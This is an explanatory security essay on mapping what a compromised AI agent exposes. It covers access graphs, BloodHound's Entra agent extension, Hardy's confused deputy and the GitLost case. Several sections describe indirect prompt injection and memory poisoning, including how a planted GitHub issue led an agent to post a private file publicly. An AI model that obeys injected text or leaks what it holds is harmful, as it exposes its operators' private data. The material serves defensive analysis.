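# Counting an AI agent as an asset when mapping what a compromise exposes

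## What an exposure map records and what an agent adds to it

An exposure map starts from one compromised laptop, account or program and lists what an attacker who has taken it over could read, change or control. Security teams draw these maps during an incident to decide what to shut off first, and at other times to decide what to protect. They now also have to decide how to map AI agents, which are language models that act on someone's behalf through tools such as email, databases or a command line. An agent clearly belongs on the map as a route, since whoever controls it can get to the systems behind it. It is less clear whether it also belongs there as something to steal or tamper with for its own sake.

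The questions behind an exposure map predate AI agents. Under the *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for federal civilian agencies, responders establish which accounts the intruder has compromised and with what privileges, whether the intruder has a lasting foothold or is moving to other machines, and whether data has left the network. Much of containment then consists of making stolen secrets useless by changing administrators' passwords and replacing private keys and application secrets. Responders also withdraw privileged access.

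### Assets, credentials and the blast radius

An asset is anything whose theft, alteration or loss would harm its owner. The glossary entry for *asset* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects official definitions. One is as broad as "anything that has value to a person or organization", and several of the others count data, software and reputation alongside hardware. A page of notes can therefore be an asset, and so can the accuracy of those notes.

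A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves an identity to another system. Agents often carry OAuth tokens, which let one application use a person's or organisation's account in another without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out the standard, and a draft successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Internet Engineering Task Force, 2021), gave the reasons for it. If people give several applications the same password, they cannot cut off one without cutting off all of them, and a break-in at any one exposes everything the password protects. Each token instead has its own scope and lifetime.

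That lifetime can be long. Watson (*OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, 2026) distinguishes the access token, which opens the protected data, from the refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without prompting the user again. Spotify introduced a six-month limit on the refresh tokens it issues to outside developers' apps only in June 2026 (*Introducing refresh token expiration*, 2026).

The blast radius is the set of things harmed or reachable once one component is compromised. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding the blast radius* takes the metaphor from physics and focuses on everything within reach of the bomb rather than on where it went off. This focus seems right for a stolen laptop with nothing on it, but it is riskier when the compromised component itself holds many valuable assets.

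Microsoft builds such a map into its Defender portal, a console for investigating attacks. An analyst picks a compromised node, and the software draws possible paths from it to targets that the organisation has marked as critical, starting with the eight it rates highest. The search stops after at most seven steps, or three in environments that mix cloud and on-premises systems. Microsoft describes the result as an approximation. An attacker may not take a path that the map shows, and the map leaves out techniques that nobody has modelled yet. It also depends on the list of critical assets, so if nobody has put an agent's stored notes on that list, presumably no path will end at them. In Microsoft's documentation, the assets tab for an incident has headings for devices, users, mailboxes, apps and cloud resources. An agent could fit under apps, but the contents of its memory would not clearly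 fit under any heading.

### One request, followed through an agent

When someone asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, five parts are involved: the model, its context, and the agent's persistent memory, credentials and tools.

The context is the text the model is given during the task. Ordinary software around the model assembles it from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and any notes saved from earlier sessions, then sends it to the model. Commonly, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents its main programming interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. The first place to look for the conversation is therefore the software that runs the agent and the storage behind it.

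The model first replies with a request to use the mail tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and presents an OAuth token to the mail provider, which checks the token and returns the messages. A careful design keeps the token in a separate store, outside the context, but the messages do enter the context. For the length of the task, it holds the text of perhaps forty emails, including any salaries, contract terms or medical appointments they mention. The survey *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the general pattern as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates the state, and repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. This task may need only two or three turns of the loop before the agent returns the summary.

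The agent may then save information to load again in later sessions. For example, it might note that the user likes short summaries, or that a supplier has promised a contract by Friday. This information is called persistent memory, and it may be stored in a file on the user's machine or in a vendor's database.

An agent's context and its persistent memory last for very different lengths of time. The context is lost when the session ends unless someone keeps a copy, which defenders have good reason to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends monitoring user prompts, tool calls and interactions with memory, and keeping comprehensive logs. Those logs can preserve much of the context. Persistent memory lasts until a person or a retention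 rule deletes it.

A token lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. A participant in the undated forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period* quoted Google's documentation at the time, under which a token might stop working if the user withdrew access, if nobody had used it for six months, or if the user changed the password and the token covered Gmail. An agent that summarises the mail every morning would use its token daily, so the token would never expire from inactivity.

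An agent's contents are its context, persistent memory and credentials. It reaches other systems through its tools. The model is often a rented service shared with thousands of other customers, and stealing the model is a separate subject.

### Instructions hidden in the mail

Anyone who knows the address can write to that mailbox, so an outsider can influence the agent without a password or access to the machine it runs on. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can handle commands and data separately. A language model receives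 both as the same kind of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all of it. A job applicant can therefore hide a sentence in a CV that a screening model treats as an order from the employer. Developers can lower the risk by marking untrusted text or training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix.

### A weaker and a stronger claim

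The weaker claim about agents and exposure maps is that a map must include the agent because attackers can reach other systems through it. *AgentGuardian* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, describes a threat model in which the attacker exploits the agent's trusted access to files and email rather than attacking the agent as software. The weaker claim is hard to dispute once an agent can send mail or write to a database.

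The stronger claim is that the agent's contents are a target in themselves, even if an attacker touches no other system. Some published work already assumes this. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) names the correctness of the agent's answers and the integrity of its stored memory as the main things at risk, without mentioning the systems behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to the same view when they write that gathering prompts, organisational data and API keys in one system makes it "an attractive target".

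Neither source settles the question. A threat model starts from an assumption about what is worth protecting, and the agencies cite no incident in that passage to show that attackers value the same things. API keys are also a weak example for the stronger claim, because a thief wants a key mainly for the access it gives.

Whether a team sees the agent only as a route to other systems or also as a target affects how it responds to a compromise. If the agent is only a route, cutting its connections and revoking its tokens deals with the problem, apart from whatever the attacker did beforehand. If its contents are also a target, the team still has to find out what the attacker read and check the agent's memory for entries that should not be there.

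### Copied, altered, borrowed

Attackers can do three different things with an agent, and incident reports do not always keep them apart.

An attacker who compromises an agent can copy the information it holds. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats, includes the disclosure of sensitive information from an agent's context and persistent memory, either directly or through its tools. The owner still has the information afterwards and may not notice that it was copied.

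Attackers can alter what an agent stores, for example by getting a false note about a supplier's bank details into its memory. They can do this without stealing any data. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when the material persists and affects later sessions. The damage can outlast the attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that the retention that lets an agent accumulate knowledge also leaves it open to lasting compromise.

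An attacker can also borrow the agent's authority without stealing anything, by getting the agent to act for them with its own valid token and tools. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, describe an agent with permission to read email. The permission check gives the same result whether the agent summarises meeting notes or picks out password-reset links. A program that someone induces to misuse its legitimate authority in this way is called a confused deputy. The attacker may leave the agent's memory and credentials unchanged, so a case of pure borrowing supports the weaker claim but not the stronger one.

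Real incidents combine these. An attacker might use an agent's authority to copy a file, or alter its memory to use its authority later.

### The revocation question

To help distinguish the claims, we can ask whether anything would still be lost or corrupted if the owner had revoked the agent's credentials before anyone used them and the attacker had touched no system the agent could reach.

If the owner of a stolen password changes it before the thief tries it, the stolen password is useless. If the owner also used it elsewhere, it still works there until the owner changes it there too. A password matters because of what it gives access to.

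Changing every lock in the house doesn't undo the theft of a diary, because the thief has already read it. New locks also don't remove an entry that an intruder forged in a diary left on the desk, and the owner may read that entry a month later and act on it.

An agent holds information of both kinds. Its tokens are like the password. Its context and memory are more like the diary, although they can also contain passwords.

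Some cases are less clear under this test. A copied context may contain emails that are also in the mailbox. This counts as a yes, because the owner has lost the privacy of those emails even though the attacker never touched the mailbox and its access logs will show nothing unusual. A poisoned memory is harder to classify. If it leads the agent to give its user bad advice, the harm needs no other system. If its only purpose is to make the agent send files to a stranger later, most of the harm still requires a tool, and revoking the token would prevent it, though the false entry would remain. The test also doesn't measure severity. An hour's use of a stolen token can do far more damage than the loss of a year of notes about how someone likes their summaries.

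The same question applies to every case in the following sections, from bulk thefts of OAuth tokens to companies planting recommendations in assistants' memories.

### Perhaps it is just another server

A serious objection is that the stronger claim is true but not new. Servers have always held secrets and files. Changing passwords doesn't recover a stolen customer database any more than it recovers an agent's stolen memory, yet nobody thinks databases need a new theory. An agent's memory is a file or a table, its tokens sit in some kind of secret store, and a competent inventory already lists both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the objection some support by calling AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advising organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks.

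The objection is at its best on copying. A stolen transcript is a stolen document, whichever program produced it.

An exposure map is less suited to recording alteration. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that run on their users' own machines and store their state there. If a hidden instruction takes over such an agent, the hostile write comes from the same account and goes to the same files as when the agent saves a legitimate note, so file permissions alone cannot distinguish them. On an ordinary server, a change to a configuration file by an unexpected account is a useful warning, but here the account is the expected one. The agent will also load the altered note into its context, where, as David C's account implies, nothing firmly separates a remembered fact from an instruction.

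Agents may differ from other programs only in degree in this respect. A spam filter that learns from incoming mail also stores what strangers send it and acts on it later. Either way, a defender can still check the inventory. It may list the machine the agent runs on, but it would also have to record what the agent's memory contains, whose text can end up there, and which tokens the agent holds.

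## An access graph that includes agents: BloodHound and Microsoft Entra

An inventory lists machines, tokens and memory files but doesn't show how an intruder could get from one to another. As Andy Robbins recalls in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, John Lambert of Microsoft said in 2015 that defenders think in lists while attackers think in graphs. Robbins co-created BloodHound, a program that draws such graphs. Its commercial edition has had an extension for AI agents in Microsoft's products since July 2026. SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, sells that edition and has an interest in persuading customers that agents belong in the graph, so its account needs checking against other sources, including Microsoft's documentation.

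### Nodes, edges and reachability

An access graph is a diagram that shows identities and systems as nodes, with a directed edge from one node to another if the first can control, use or read the second. For example, an edge from a clerk to a database means the clerk can read the database, but it doesn't imply that the database has any power over the clerk.

*Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025) explains how to choose an edge's direction with the example of a user who belongs to a security group. BloodHound draws the edge from the user to the group because members gain the group's privileges, while the group gains no control over its members. Robbins compares the resulting graph to a map of one-way streets.

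A node is reachable from a starting node if someone can get to it by following edges in the direction they point. To find every reachable node, a program begins with the starting node, adds every node its edges lead to, then does the same for each newly added node until there are no more to add. The resulting set is the starting node's blast radius, as far as the graph can measure it.

The reachable set includes every node an attacker can get to, however many steps away it is. A single new edge can therefore add many nodes, because everything reachable through it is included too. Adding an edge never makes the set smaller, so a map with missing edges but no incorrect ones can understate what an attacker can reach but never overstate it.

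### From attack graphs to BloodHound

According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Phillips and Swiler introduced the term "attack graph" in 1998. Each node in these graphs was a possible state of the whole system during an attack, and the number of states grows very quickly. From 2002, Sheyner popularised the use of model checkers, programs that explore every state a system can reach. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) reports that in one of Sheyner's studies, a network with five computers and eight exploits took two hours to process and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Later researchers found more compact forms, including one whose size grows only polynomially with the number of components in the network.

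*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used a simpler graph, much closer to the ones security teams draw today. Its nodes were machines, accounts and security groups, and an edge meant that one could control another. If an attacker takes over Alice's desktop while she is logged in, the attacker can act as Alice and reach every machine she administers, then the accounts of whoever logs in to those machines. The paper calls this an identity snowball attack. In a test on an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, the system proposed edges to remove, and an administrator accepted or rejected each one. The accepted changes cut by 96% the number of machines from which an attack could snowball through a large part of the organisation.

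Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound as free software in August 2016. It mapped Active Directory, the Microsoft service that holds the accounts and permissions of a Windows network. According to the abstract of their launch talk at DEF CON, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016), testers had until then gathered credentials, looked for machines those credentials opened, moved on and repeated the process. They could see the whole path only once they had reached the end of it. The first version of BloodHound had three kinds of node (users, computers and groups) and three kinds of edge. In their slides, *Finding Our Path*, the developers credit Heat-ray among their sources and describe the tool as "Google Maps for Active Directory".

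Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, calls attack-graph analysis standard practice in industry and says real Active Directory graphs have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges.

BloodHound's early decision not to give logon tokens their own nodes matters for agents. When someone logs on to a Windows computer, the system creates a token there that proves the user's identity to other machines, and whoever controls the computer can use it to impersonate that user. BloodHound represents this as an edge from the computer to the user. Robbins gives a practical reason: the software collects its data remotely, and the token's permissions can be read only on the computer itself. The graph is also meant to model the outcomes of a system's access decisions and leave out the mechanisms that produce them.

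### An agent that acts as its maker

Shamir (2026) describes the new extension in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*. The extension maps agents and identities in Entra, Microsoft's cloud service for accounts and permissions, and in Copilot Studio, where employees can build agents with little or no programming. It also covers Power Automate, which runs automated workflows, and part of Azure AI Foundry, a platform for developers. Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, describes the extension as a preview that customers apply to use.

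The most important new edge is AZAgent_ActsAs. In Copilot Studio, an agent's maker is the person who builds it. According to Microsoft's documentation, a maker who adds a tool that has to sign in to another service can supply their own credentials for it. Anyone who uses the agent then reaches that service as the maker. Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information or carry out actions that only the maker's account has permission for.

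The extension draws the "acts as" edge from the agent to the identity it uses. Combined with an edge from each person who may invoke the agent, this gives a path from an employee to the agent, then to the maker, and then to whatever the maker can open. Someone who reviewed only the employee's permissions would find nothing wrong. The employee is allowed to use the agent, the maker chose the connection on purpose, and the maker needs access to the data for work. Shamir points out that each of these settings can look reasonable on its own.

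It is harder to tell how often agents run this way, because accounts of the default differ. In a post on common mistakes, Microsoft (2026) writes that tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials by default and that makers get a warning if they change this, but the same post says that certain tools default to the maker's authentication. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that a tool's connection defaults to the creator's credentials. A security team probably has to check each of its agents, by hand or with software.

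Administrators can remove these edges by forbidding maker-provided credentials, but each user then has to sign in personally. Microsoft cautions that agents which run on a schedule or in the background will fail, since nobody is there to sign in. An organisation that wants an agent to work overnight therefore has a good reason to keep allowing these credentials.

Some agents don't require callers to sign in, so anyone with the link can use them. If such an agent also works with its maker's credentials, a stranger can reach resources that normally require an account. Shamir attributes the problem to the combination, since a company may well want a public agent and a maker may well need privileged access. Different teams may review the two settings and approve both. The combination breaks what security engineers call the clean source principle. Ngo explains that under this principle, anything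 a system's security depends on must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. Here the security of the maker's account depends on an agent that anyone with the link can operate.

Microsoft describes a similar case in which someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent, connects it to a company database and switches off authentication because the agent is "only" for internal use. It says that such agents exist in real environments and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one, but it gives no figures.

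### A support assistant, step by step

An invented example shows how the "acts as" edge changes a map. A company has three data stores: a ticket system, billing records and customer contracts. One employee can read only the ticket system but can also invoke a support assistant, which acts as its maker. The maker can read the billing records and the contracts but not the ticket system.

The graph has five edges. Two lead from the employee to the ticket system and the assistant. A third leads from the assistant to the maker, and the last two lead from the maker to the billing records and the contracts. If the company makes the assistant public, the graph gains a sixth edge, from an anonymous caller to the assistant.

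| | Starting from the employee | Starting from an anonymous caller, if the assistant is public |
|---|---|---|
| First round adds | Ticket system, assistant | Assistant |
| Second round adds | Maker | Maker |
| Third round adds | Billing records, contracts | Billing records, contracts |
| Data stores reached | 3 | 2 |
| Data stores reached without the assistant | 1 | 0 |

The number of stores the employee can reach rises from one to three, although nobody changed the employee's permissions or the settings on any store. The number the anonymous caller can reach rises from zero to two. The entire increase comes from the edge between the assistant and its maker. If the company deletes that edge by making the assistant use its callers' credentials, the counts fall back to one and zero.

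This strongly supports the weaker claim, that the agent belongs on the map as a route. A map that showed every person and store but not the assistant would miss two reachable stores from either starting point. The argument doesn't require much trust in SpecterOps, because Microsoft's documentation confirms that agents can work on their makers' credentials, and the rest only requires counting the stores that can be reached. Nobody has to trick the model, because the assistant is answering a question from someone the company allows to ask it. An attacker could also exploit the assistant as a confused deputy.

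The counts are still approximate. Taken literally, the graph implies that the assistant can do anything its maker can do, but a real assistant has only the tools connected to it. If the maker could also read payroll but had never given the assistant a payroll tool, the employee's count would rise to four, even though the employee couldn't get salaries by asking the assistant. The higher count may be more accurate for people who can edit the agent. Shamir notes that a co-author may be able to change an agent's instructions or tool settings while it keeps running on someone else's credentials.

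The graph can also miss people. If the assistant reads customers' emails, a customer could try indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft lists agents that might be induced this way to email internal data to outsiders. The relationships that SpecterOps lists for Copilot Studio include an agent's owners and the people who may invoke it, but not the people whose writing it reads. A customer who can write to a non-public assistant but can't invoke it therefore has no edge to it and a count of zero. An edge for that customer would be hard to define, because an injected instruction works only some of the time and the graph has no way to record that. If anything, the extension understates the case for including agents in the graph.

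### Blueprints and flows

In the support example, one agent borrows one person's access. In Entra, a single object can also control many agents. Under Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities, each agent identity is created from a blueprint. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that administrators can add credentials only to the blueprint, and that a credential added there authenticates every identity created from that blueprint. Datadog, like SpecterOps, sells security software, but its account of blueprints is independent of SpecterOps's and agrees with it.

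A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, which is one organisation's separate part of Entra. Each agent identity can also have a user account, so that the agent can have a mailbox or join a Teams channel. Including the blueprint's own local identity, that makes a maximum of 501 identities per tenant. In Microsoft's older arrangement for applications, each registration had only one identity per tenant.

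Microsoft places some limits on these identities, such as barring them from the Global Administrator role. But Datadog reports that administrators can assign them the Exchange Administrator role or the Global Reader role, which gives broad read access. Agent identities can also inherit permissions through their blueprint. Inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity itself, so someone who inspects only that identity's record could underestimate its access. A supplier can publish a blueprint that its customers use to create agents in their own tenants. Anyone who takes over that blueprint at the supplier can then act as the customers' agents.

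On the access graph, a blueprint is a node with up to 250 edges to agent identities in each tenant. The extension connects those identities to the records Entra already keeps for software accounts, so a path can continue into the cloud resources the identities have permission to use. A responder who finds suspicious activity from one agent identity would do well to check its blueprint before deciding how far the damage could extend. The central credential also helps defenders, because nobody can add a credential to an individual agent identity. An intruder who controls an identity therefore can't leave a private key there for later use.

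Flows change identity in a different way. An agent in Copilot Studio can hand a job to a Power Automate flow, which can start a second flow, and each may have its own connections with built-in credentials. When the second flow opens a file, the file service may check only the account behind that flow's connection, not whether the employee who asked the original question is allowed to see the file.

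### What the extension leaves out

SpecterOps draws an edge only when it can confirm the relationship. Microsoft doesn't make every relevant setting available to outside software in a clean form, so the extension creates an "acts as" edge only after confirming that the agent doesn't use its caller's identity. Where it can't collect and validate a relationship reliably, it leaves the edge out. Shamir names these omissions:

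- who shares a connection with whom
- access from a connection to an identity
- people who may run a flow but not edit it
- several relationships in Foundry's data plane, the side of the service that handles data and requests as opposed to administration.

The extension covers little of Foundry. It includes projects and the roles people hold over a whole account. Support is still in development for agents and their identities, the connections and roles inside individual projects, and the links from one agent to another.

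In Shamir's view, an attack graph is useful only if its edges have "defensible semantics", meaning that each one stands for something an attacker could really do. A false edge may lead an administrator to spend a day removing a harmless permission, or to stop trusting the graph.

Earlier graphs often included edges that an attacker might not have been able to use. Dunagan and colleagues kept the edge from a computer to a user after the user had logged out, on the worst-case assumption that people return to the same machines. BloodHound's developers couldn't collect firewall rules, so they drew edges that a firewall might have blocked. Robbins defends this as an informed assumption, based on several years' experience of hundreds of corporate networks where internal firewalls were seldom an obstacle. Agents on these platforms are too new for anyone to have a comparable record, so SpecterOps's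 caution about adding edges is reasonable, but it means that the absence of edges in part of the graph is weak evidence of safety.

This may matter most for flows. The extension maps flows and the connections they use, but it doesn't create edges for access from a connection to an identity. That phrase seems to refer to the account behind a stored connection. If so, a path through a flow would end at the connection and leave out the data beyond it. If the support assistant reached the billing records and contracts through a flow, the map might show only one of the three stores the employee could reach.

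### The same map with the memory full or empty

Shamir lists what the extension models and what it leaves out, and persistent memory is on neither list. The announcement repeatedly uses the word "context", but to mean the identity under which an action runs. It doesn't describe the text given to the model as something an attacker could read. The closest it comes is a remark about co-authors who change an agent's instructions, but that remark is about what the altered agent could do with someone else's credentials.

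The software that gathers the data also does not read credentials or the secrets in Azure's Key Vault store. This is a sensible precaution, since a mapping tool with a copy of every secret would be a valuable target for attackers. Dunagan and colleagues warned that the database behind their graph needed protection, even though it held only the routes.

The extension maps what an attacker can reach through an agent. Shamir writes that "the real risk often exists downstream". In an independent review of Entra Agent ID, Compass Security (2026) raises similar questions about who controls the agent identities, how they authenticate and what they can access.

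The map leaves out the agent's memory. The support assistant could have a persistent memory holding a year of notes on customers' complaints, and the map would still show the employee reaching three stores and the anonymous caller two. Nothing on it would change if an intruder copied the notes or added a false one. If the company then revoked the maker's credentials, the "acts as" edge would disappear, the counts would return to one and zero, and the map would show no remaining harm. Using the map to answer the revocation question would therefore give the same result however much the notes were worth.

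The extension therefore has little bearing on the stronger claim, about the agent's own contents. SpecterOps studies how attackers move, but its choice to map routes is only weak evidence that routes matter more than contents, because it sells a tool for finding routes and can map only what Microsoft's systems let it collect. Robbins advises people whose data forms no multi-step paths to use an ordinary database instead. BloodHound lets users add their own node types, so a team could put an agent's memory on the map, as some research graphs already do.

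## Authority misused without theft: the confused deputy from 1988 to GitHub's agents

An outsider with no permission can sometimes turn a program into a confused deputy and get as much as an employee whom the company allows to question its support assistant. The term comes from an incident in the late 1970s that did not involve AI.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. The statistics file was in a protected directory, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files there.

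The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The user had no authority to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's authority. The compiler's licence allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the protected directory, but that directory didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a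 new one appeared. In Hardy's view, the code was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence.

He traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's licence for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. The system therefore applied Tymshare's licence to a file name the customer had supplied.

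Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. This would have stopped the overwriting, but some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protecting. Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand it another for the debugging output. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over, and typing the file's name wouldn't give the compiler permission to write there.

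Hardy reported that capability systems were usually smaller than conventional ones. That claim deserves some caution because he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on it. GNU's *confused deputy* says more generally that the problem can arise whenever designation (saying which thing to act on) is separate from authorization (having permission to act on it).

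### GitLost

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. In February 2026 it introduced Agentic Workflows, which let a team write instructions in plain English for an agent to carry out when something happens in a repository. The agent might sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that members of the public can post on a public repository. This involves reading text from strangers, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published that March, acknowledges that agents "must consume untrusted inputs".

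Sasi Levi leads research at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Levi's *GitLost* disclosed on July 6, 2026 that an outsider could use such an agent to read private repositories. The vulnerable workflow started when an issue was assigned. It read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

In this indirect prompt injection, Levi's team posted an issue that looked like a routine business request but contained instructions for the agent. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its text in a public comment. The attacker needed no password and no access to the private repository.

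The researchers demonstrated the attack on repositories they controlled, and the leaked material was a README, the file that introduces a project. They got past GitHub's safeguards only after trying several variations, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often. Two months later, Cross (2026) reported in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that nobody had confirmed a real attack of this kind. The basic weakness was already known. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs had found that malicious issues could make a user's agent leak private data through a different GitHub integration, according to BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025).

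GitHub said little in public when the flaw came out. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that it didn't respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site, although it knew that Noma planned to publish. Noma thought no code change could fix the problem and had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note at the time.

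### A flaw or a bad setting?

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the settings in its title, and there is a good case for this view. GitHub's FAQ explains that a workflow can read other repositories only if its operator supplies a personal access token, a credential tied to someone's account, that covers them. The operator can limit that token to selected repositories or let it cover all of them. A month before the disclosure, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could run on a token built into GitHub's automation service, but an operator who wanted an agent to read private repositories as well still had to arrange it deliberately.

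GitHub had also described this limit of its design before the disclosure. Its *Security Architecture* describes several layers of protection, one of which splits a workflow into stages and controls what passes between them. GitHub states there that this layer doesn't protect against permissions that someone allocated wrongly when creating a credential or configuring the workflow.

But everyone at Tymshare could have offered a similar defence. The compiler's programmers had written correct code, the engineers had a sensible reason for the licence, and the operating system applied its rules properly. A team that wants useful replies to bug reports may likewise have a sensible reason to let its agent consult a private repository. Calling the result a misconfiguration is accurate, but it doesn't help the team notice the problem in advance, because the problem appears only when someone considers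 the agent's access and the incoming text together.

This matters more now that the feature is widely available. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub took it out of preview on October 28 and offered it for every repository on its public site. *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (InfoQ, 2026) notes that how well the protections work still depends on how each team configures its workflows.

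### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

GitHub's agent can read repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The agent's software sends requests to an MCP server, a program that offers the tools. The server often connects the agent to another service, such as a document store, and needs a token to use that service, so developers can easily build a confused deputy by accident.

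The simplest way to make an MCP server a confused deputy is to give it one token for all users. Suppose a company puts an MCP server in front of its document store and gives it a token that opens every folder. An intern asks an agent for the salary file, and the server forwards the request with its own token. The store returns the file because the token is valid and the server is trusted. The intern's own permissions are never checked unless the server checks them. BloodHound's "acts as" edge records much the same arrangement in Copilot Studio.

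A server can also create a security risk by accepting tokens meant for another service and passing them along. An untrustworthy service that a user once signed in to may hold a token in the user's name. It can present that token to an MCP server that doesn't check which service the token was meant for, and act as the user there. If the server then forwards the token to the document store, the store may have no reliable record of who made the request.

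An MCP server may register once with an outside service and use that registration for every application that connects through it. After a user approves the server, the outside service may store the approval and skip the consent prompt next time. An attacker who connects a new application to the same server may then use consent that the user gave for a different application.

Since June 2025, the protocol's authorization specification has had rules against all of this except the single all-powerful token. An application must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for anyone else. A server that calls another service must get a separate token for that service and may not forward the one it received. If it shares one registration among many applications, it must ask for the user's consent to each one. In an essay on Hardy's legacy, TinyFish calls narrow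 permissions and tokens bound to one recipient core mechanisms of capability-based security, and remarks that the specification uses them without mentioning the capability literature.

A token bound to one recipient only partly resembles Hardy's capabilities. Only that recipient can accept it, but the token doesn't specify what it may be used for, so one that opens every folder in the document store can still satisfy the rule. The rule would not have prevented GitLost either, because the token was meant for GitHub and the agent's software presented it to GitHub. Authorization is also optional in the protocol, and a server running on the user's machine normally takes its credentials from local settings instead.

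### Why a valid identity does not show that anyone asked

When the agent requested the private README, GitHub could check that the token was genuine and that it covered the repository, and both were true. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, similarly notes that the system checks whether the compiler may write to the billing file, and that the check succeeds.

Stronger proof of identity would not have helped. Even if the organisation had given the agent its own identity and demanded fresh proof with every request, GitHub would still have correctly identified the organisation's agent as the requester. The check establishes which program is making the request, but not whether anyone entitled to the file wanted the program to fetch it.

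Checking who started the workflow might not have helped either. In Noma's test, assigning an issue started the agent, and strangers can't normally assign issues in somebody else's repository. But the organisation's own automation assigned this one, so a check would have found a trusted account, even though the text the agent then read came from outside.

In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the problem as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions are held and where its inputs come from. A programmer could find the line in the compiler that writes the debugging output and attach the customer's authority to it. A language model has no such line, and its request doesn't reliably record whether the operator's instructions or the stranger's issue prompted it.

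For this reason, Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to agents. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes tokens as "imported capabilities" that limit what each component can affect. But a token that covers every repository in an organisation is more like the compiler's licence than one of Hardy's capabilities, because it grants permission while the model names the repository, and whatever the model has read can influence which one it names. A token for a single repository is much closer to Hardy's capabilities.

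### What limits on each request can prevent

An organisation can go further and grant authority separately for each request, so that an agent replying to an issue in a public repository can only read that repository and comment on that issue. The GitLost instructions would then have failed even if the model had followed them, because the agent would have had no access to the private file.

The limit works only if ordinary software sets it before the model reads the stranger's text. If the model reads the issue first and then requests whatever access the task seems to need, the attacker can influence that request. A fixed limit also helps less when a task requires private material. If the agent needs the private repository to diagnose a bug, the limit has to allow access to it, and the agent might then quote from it in public.

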